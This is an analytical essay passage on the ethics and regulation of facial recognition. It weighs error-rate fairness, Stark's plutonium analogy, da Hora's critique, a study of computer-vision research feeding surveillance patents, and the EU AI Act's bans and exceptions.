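Facial recognition software can be equally accurate for everyone and still burden some people more than others, depending on where the police use it. Suppose it wrongly flags one face in every 10,000 it scans, whoever the person is. If station cameras scan each of a district's 50,000 residents 100 times a year, the software will raise about 500 false alarms there. In a district of the same size where cameras scan each resident five times a year, it will raise about 25. Da Hora reports that 90.5 percent of the people arrested through facial recognition in Brazil between March and October 2019 were black. Many of those matches may have been correct, so the figure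 doesn't measure the software's error rate. It could reflect where the police put their cameras or whom they put on their watchlists, and more accurate software wouldn't change either.

Another objection is that facial recognition can do harm even when it identifies people correctly. A police force that wants the name of everyone at a rally will do more harm with accurate software than with inaccurate software, so people who object to this use will think better accuracy makes the system worse. The Chinese cities that seem to have dampened protest with facial recognition presumably did so by identifying people correctly.

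The remaining objection is that people can't easily avoid facial recognition, whereas someone who doesn't want a company to track her phone can leave it at home. The American scholars Woodrow Hartzog and Evan Selinger, who want a total ban, point out that faces are hard to hide or change, that cameras are already everywhere, and that governments already hold databases of names and faces, such as those for driving licenses.

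Trying to equalize error rates can also cause harm. *Saving Face* (2020), a paper on the ethics of auditing these systems, warns against exploiting marginalized groups to get more of their faces into the data, and says that an unethical audit can create a false sense of progress. In 2019 contractors for Google reportedly offered homeless people in Atlanta five-dollar gift cards for face scans because the company wanted more pictures of people with dark skin, and the scans may well have made the product fairer.

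A facial recognition system could therefore be fair, in the sense of having equal error rates, and still be unethical. Whether a particular system is unethical depends on who uses it, on whom, and what the people it identifies can do about it.

### Stark's comparison with plutonium

Luke Stark (2019) goes further in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, where he argues that even technically perfect facial recognition would be "irredeemably discriminatory", because its fundamental problem is that it attaches numbers to faces. Racial classification has reduced people to measurements for centuries, and he thinks facial recognition inevitably continues that practice. He writes that facial recognition would push even a society without racism toward racism.

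That last claim is hard to support. Software that checks whether two photographs show the same person doesn't have to sort people by race. Da Hora agrees with much of Stark's argument, but she points out that these systems let institutions exercise power one face at a time, without needing racial categories. She expects the results to be racist anyway, because a racist history shaped the systems. Her argument is about the societies that build and use the software, and it wouldn't apply to the imaginary society in Stark's example.

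Da Hora also objects to converting faces into numbers, which she calls "computational epistemicide". She grants that people still recognize one another in everyday life, but objects that institutions treat the numbers as the authority on who somebody is and rank every other way of knowing a face below them. She accepts that measurement isn't wrong in itself, since using a thermometer isn't violent. Part of the difference, in her view, is that people may have to accept face scans to cross a border or collect welfare, and have no say in how the scans work. This is a strong objection to compulsory face scans, but mostly because they are compulsory. A phone that unlocks by face scan converts its owner's face in much the same way, but the owner can use a passcode instead. A welfare office could meet much of da Hora's objection by accepting an ordinary identity card.

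Stark's other argument is about risks and benefits, and it doesn't depend on the effects of representing faces as numbers. He says that using facial recognition to confirm people's identity online is like heating houses with plutonium, when other methods work as well and can't do as much harm. He would still allow some uses, such as a device that helps blind people recognize who is in front of them, if a regulator controlled it as strictly as a medical product.

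The comparison with plutonium fails on enforcement, because plutonium is rare and difficult to make, while anyone can download facial recognition software. Ayres feared that guarding plutonium would mean spying on citizens, and keeping this software off everybody's computers would surely take even more spying. Large databases and camera networks would be easier to control, because a city can at least find out what its own police department has bought.

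### The case for regulated use

In May 2019 San Francisco became the first American city to ban its police and other agencies from using facial recognition. The Ploughshares Monitor's *The “plutonium of AI”* (2019) reports that other people wanted regulation but no ban, because they saw legitimate uses such as finding a missing child. In 2018 the police in Delhi said they had identified almost 3,000 missing children in four days by comparing photographs of about 45,000 children in care homes with pictures from missing-person reports. But in 2019 a government ministry told a court that the system was right less than 1 percent of the time and couldn't tell boys from girls.

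Da Hora accepts that such cases are real, but replies that supporters use the rare missing child to justify permanently scanning whole populations, most of whom are neither missing nor suspected of anything. This is a good reply to people who defend street cameras by citing missing children. It applies less to the search in Delhi, which compared photographs of children in institutions and didn't scan crowds. If that kind of search worked well, a country could allow it and still ban the cameras.

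Defenders of the cameras can cite the Metropolitan Police, which reported that in the year to September 2025 its cameras in London scanned about three million faces and produced ten false alerts, and that more than 900 arrests followed. Even if these figures are right, they don't address objections to correct matches or show how many of the suspects the police would have found anyway. But they make it harder to argue that live facial recognition doesn't work.

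### What computer-vision research is used for

Finding missing people would be a weak defense of computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, if most of the field's work served other purposes. In 2025 Kalluri, Abeba Birhane and colleagues published a study in Nature of what happens to computer vision research. Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!* reports that they analyzed more than 19,000 papers from one leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. They also hand-coded a random sample of 100 papers and patents for the kind of data each one extracted. In the sample, 90 percent of the papers and 86 percent of the patents extracted data about people. Across the whole collection, about five times as many papers contributed to surveillance patents in the 2010s as in the 1990s.

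They read the sample by hand partly because a count of papers that mention people would have missed those that write only of detecting "objects" when the objects include people. 404 Media's *How the Surveillance AI Pipeline Literally Objectifies Human Beings*, about an earlier version of the study, explains that researchers often use the word this way.

Birhane told Trinity College Dublin, where she works, that the study found "pervasive and normalised surveillance", contrary to the usual story that only a small part of the field is harmful. The figures support part of this, since people are clearly a main subject of the research. But extracting data about people isn't the same as spying on them. Software that detects pedestrians so that a driverless car can avoid hitting them would count as extracting data about people. Oxford Internet Institute's *Wake up call for AI* (2025) says more cautiously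 that most of the patents "can be used" in surveillance. Many patents never become products, and a patent may cite a paper it hardly relies on.

With a sample of only 100, the true percentages could also be several points higher or lower, and one conference may not represent the whole field. The field grew enormously in those decades, so a fivefold rise in the number of papers doesn't by itself show that a larger share of research went into surveillance.

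The study does show that the politics of facial recognition can begin long before the police buy a camera. In Nasi's terms, it is evidence about how people make AI rather than what AI does. It doesn't show that computer vision had to develop this way. The United States and China produced the most papers that led to surveillance patents, and both have governments and companies that pay well for such work. Birhane also assumes that researchers have a choice, since she suggests they refuse surveillance projects or campaign to cancel them.

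### Design, restriction and refusal

People who accept that facial recognition is dangerous still disagree about what to do, partly because they disagree about where its politics lies.

| Response | Where it assumes the politics lies | What it might mean for facial recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Design for stated values | In how people build the system | A phone keeps its owner's face data to itself; a police system records every search |
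| Restrict uses | In what people do with the system | The police may not scan crowds, except in listed emergencies |
| Refuse the technology | In the thing itself | No institution identifies people by turning their faces into numbers |

Damien Williams (2026), in *On Bullshit Engines' Politics*, defends the first response. He follows Winner in thinking that people build their values into what they make, often without noticing, and he wants developers to build in the values we would choose on reflection. His example is early language software that placed "woman" close to "nurse" and far from "president" because it had learned from text people wrote. Developers can address such associations once they notice them.

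Ceresa and Ceresa (2026), in *The Democratic Ontology Deficit*, tried to measure whether values of this kind are present in language models. They looked for patterns in a model's internal activity that correspond to honesty, and others that correspond to seeing a person as the holder of a public role, such as a teacher or a judge. In one model, honesty scored 0.707 and public role scored −0.047, which is practically zero. A newer model scored 0.905 for honesty but no better for public roles and duties. They think this is because developers train models to be honest and have never tried to train them for the other values. That supports the design response, since it suggests that developers can strengthen a value by training for it. But the models were small and are now old, and the scores don't measure whether the people who use a model have any more say over their lives.

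Good design can prevent some abuses of facial recognition. If phones never send out their owners' face data, nobody gets a database of those faces to search. Design helps much less when the buyer intends the abuse. A government that wants to identify protesters will ask for a searchable database, and if one company refuses to build it, another may agree.

### What the European Union bans

The European Union's AI Act is the best-known example of restriction. It became law in 2024, and its bans have applied since February 2, 2025, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The Act bans scoring people by their social behavior, collecting faces indiscriminately from the internet to build recognition databases, and reading emotions at work or school, with some exceptions. It also bans police from using live facial recognition to identify people in public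 places. *Prohibited practices*, by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of police who put mobile cameras in a shopping mall to look for wanted people.

Each of these bans has limits. *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices*, which lists the bans, still lets the police use live identification where strictly necessary to search for missing people and victims of abduction or trafficking, or to prevent an imminent threat to life. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that the ban on live identification applies only if every part of its definition is met. If the mall's own guards ran the same cameras to look for shoplifters, the ban wouldn't cover them, though data protection law might.

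Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) explains that the Act also treats live identification differently from a search of recorded footage. The ban does not cover police who film a demonstration and run the software that evening. The Act classes such searches as high-risk and sets conditions for them, but in July 2026 the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems. A protester who fears being identified has little reason to care whether it happens during the demonstration or afterward.

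The same amendments banned AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent, and systems that make images of child sexual abuse. AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, from the Slovenian regulator, says the bans take effect on December 2, 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the ban should not stop companies from developing the technical ability to generate or alter images. Companies may not sell a system intended to make the banned images. They also may not sell a general image generator without reasonable precautions if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it. Users break the ban only if they set out to make such images, so a person who draws landscapes with a badly protected generator does not break it.

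These rules leave image generation and facial recognition legal, which fits the view that a technology's politics depend mainly on how people use it. But the duty to take precautions regulates design, and the ban on selling an app made to undress people in photographs is close to refusing a technology, though it covers only one product. The law can combine all three responses because they conflict only when somebody claims that one of them is enough.

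Restrictions also depend on enforcement. Sania and colleagues call checks that exist on paper but nobody meaningfully enforces "symbolic safeguards." A police force that already owns the cameras and software can break a rule about their use quickly and perhaps secretly, while a force that never bought them would first have to ask for the money.

### Refusing the technology

This is the best practical argument for refusal, and it doesn't depend on believing that turning faces into numbers does violence to them. Da Hora holds a similar belief, so she rejects even improved facial recognition. She suggests replacing it with digital credentials that people hold themselves, communities that vouch for their members, and public services that don't use face scans.

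Her alternatives shift power too. Whoever issues the credentials can withhold them. A village might refuse to vouch for a woman who has left her husband, and she might be better off with a machine that has no record of her marriage. Dropping the face scan where an identity card would do seems the safest of the three, because it removes a demand without creating a new gatekeeper.

A decision not to use a technology can also be reversed. In 2021 Facebook announced that it would shut down its facial recognition system and delete the face data of more than a billion people. In 2024 its parent company, Meta, began testing facial recognition again to detect scam advertisements that used celebrities' faces. The new purpose was reasonable, but people who had welcomed the 2021 announcement had no vote on the change.
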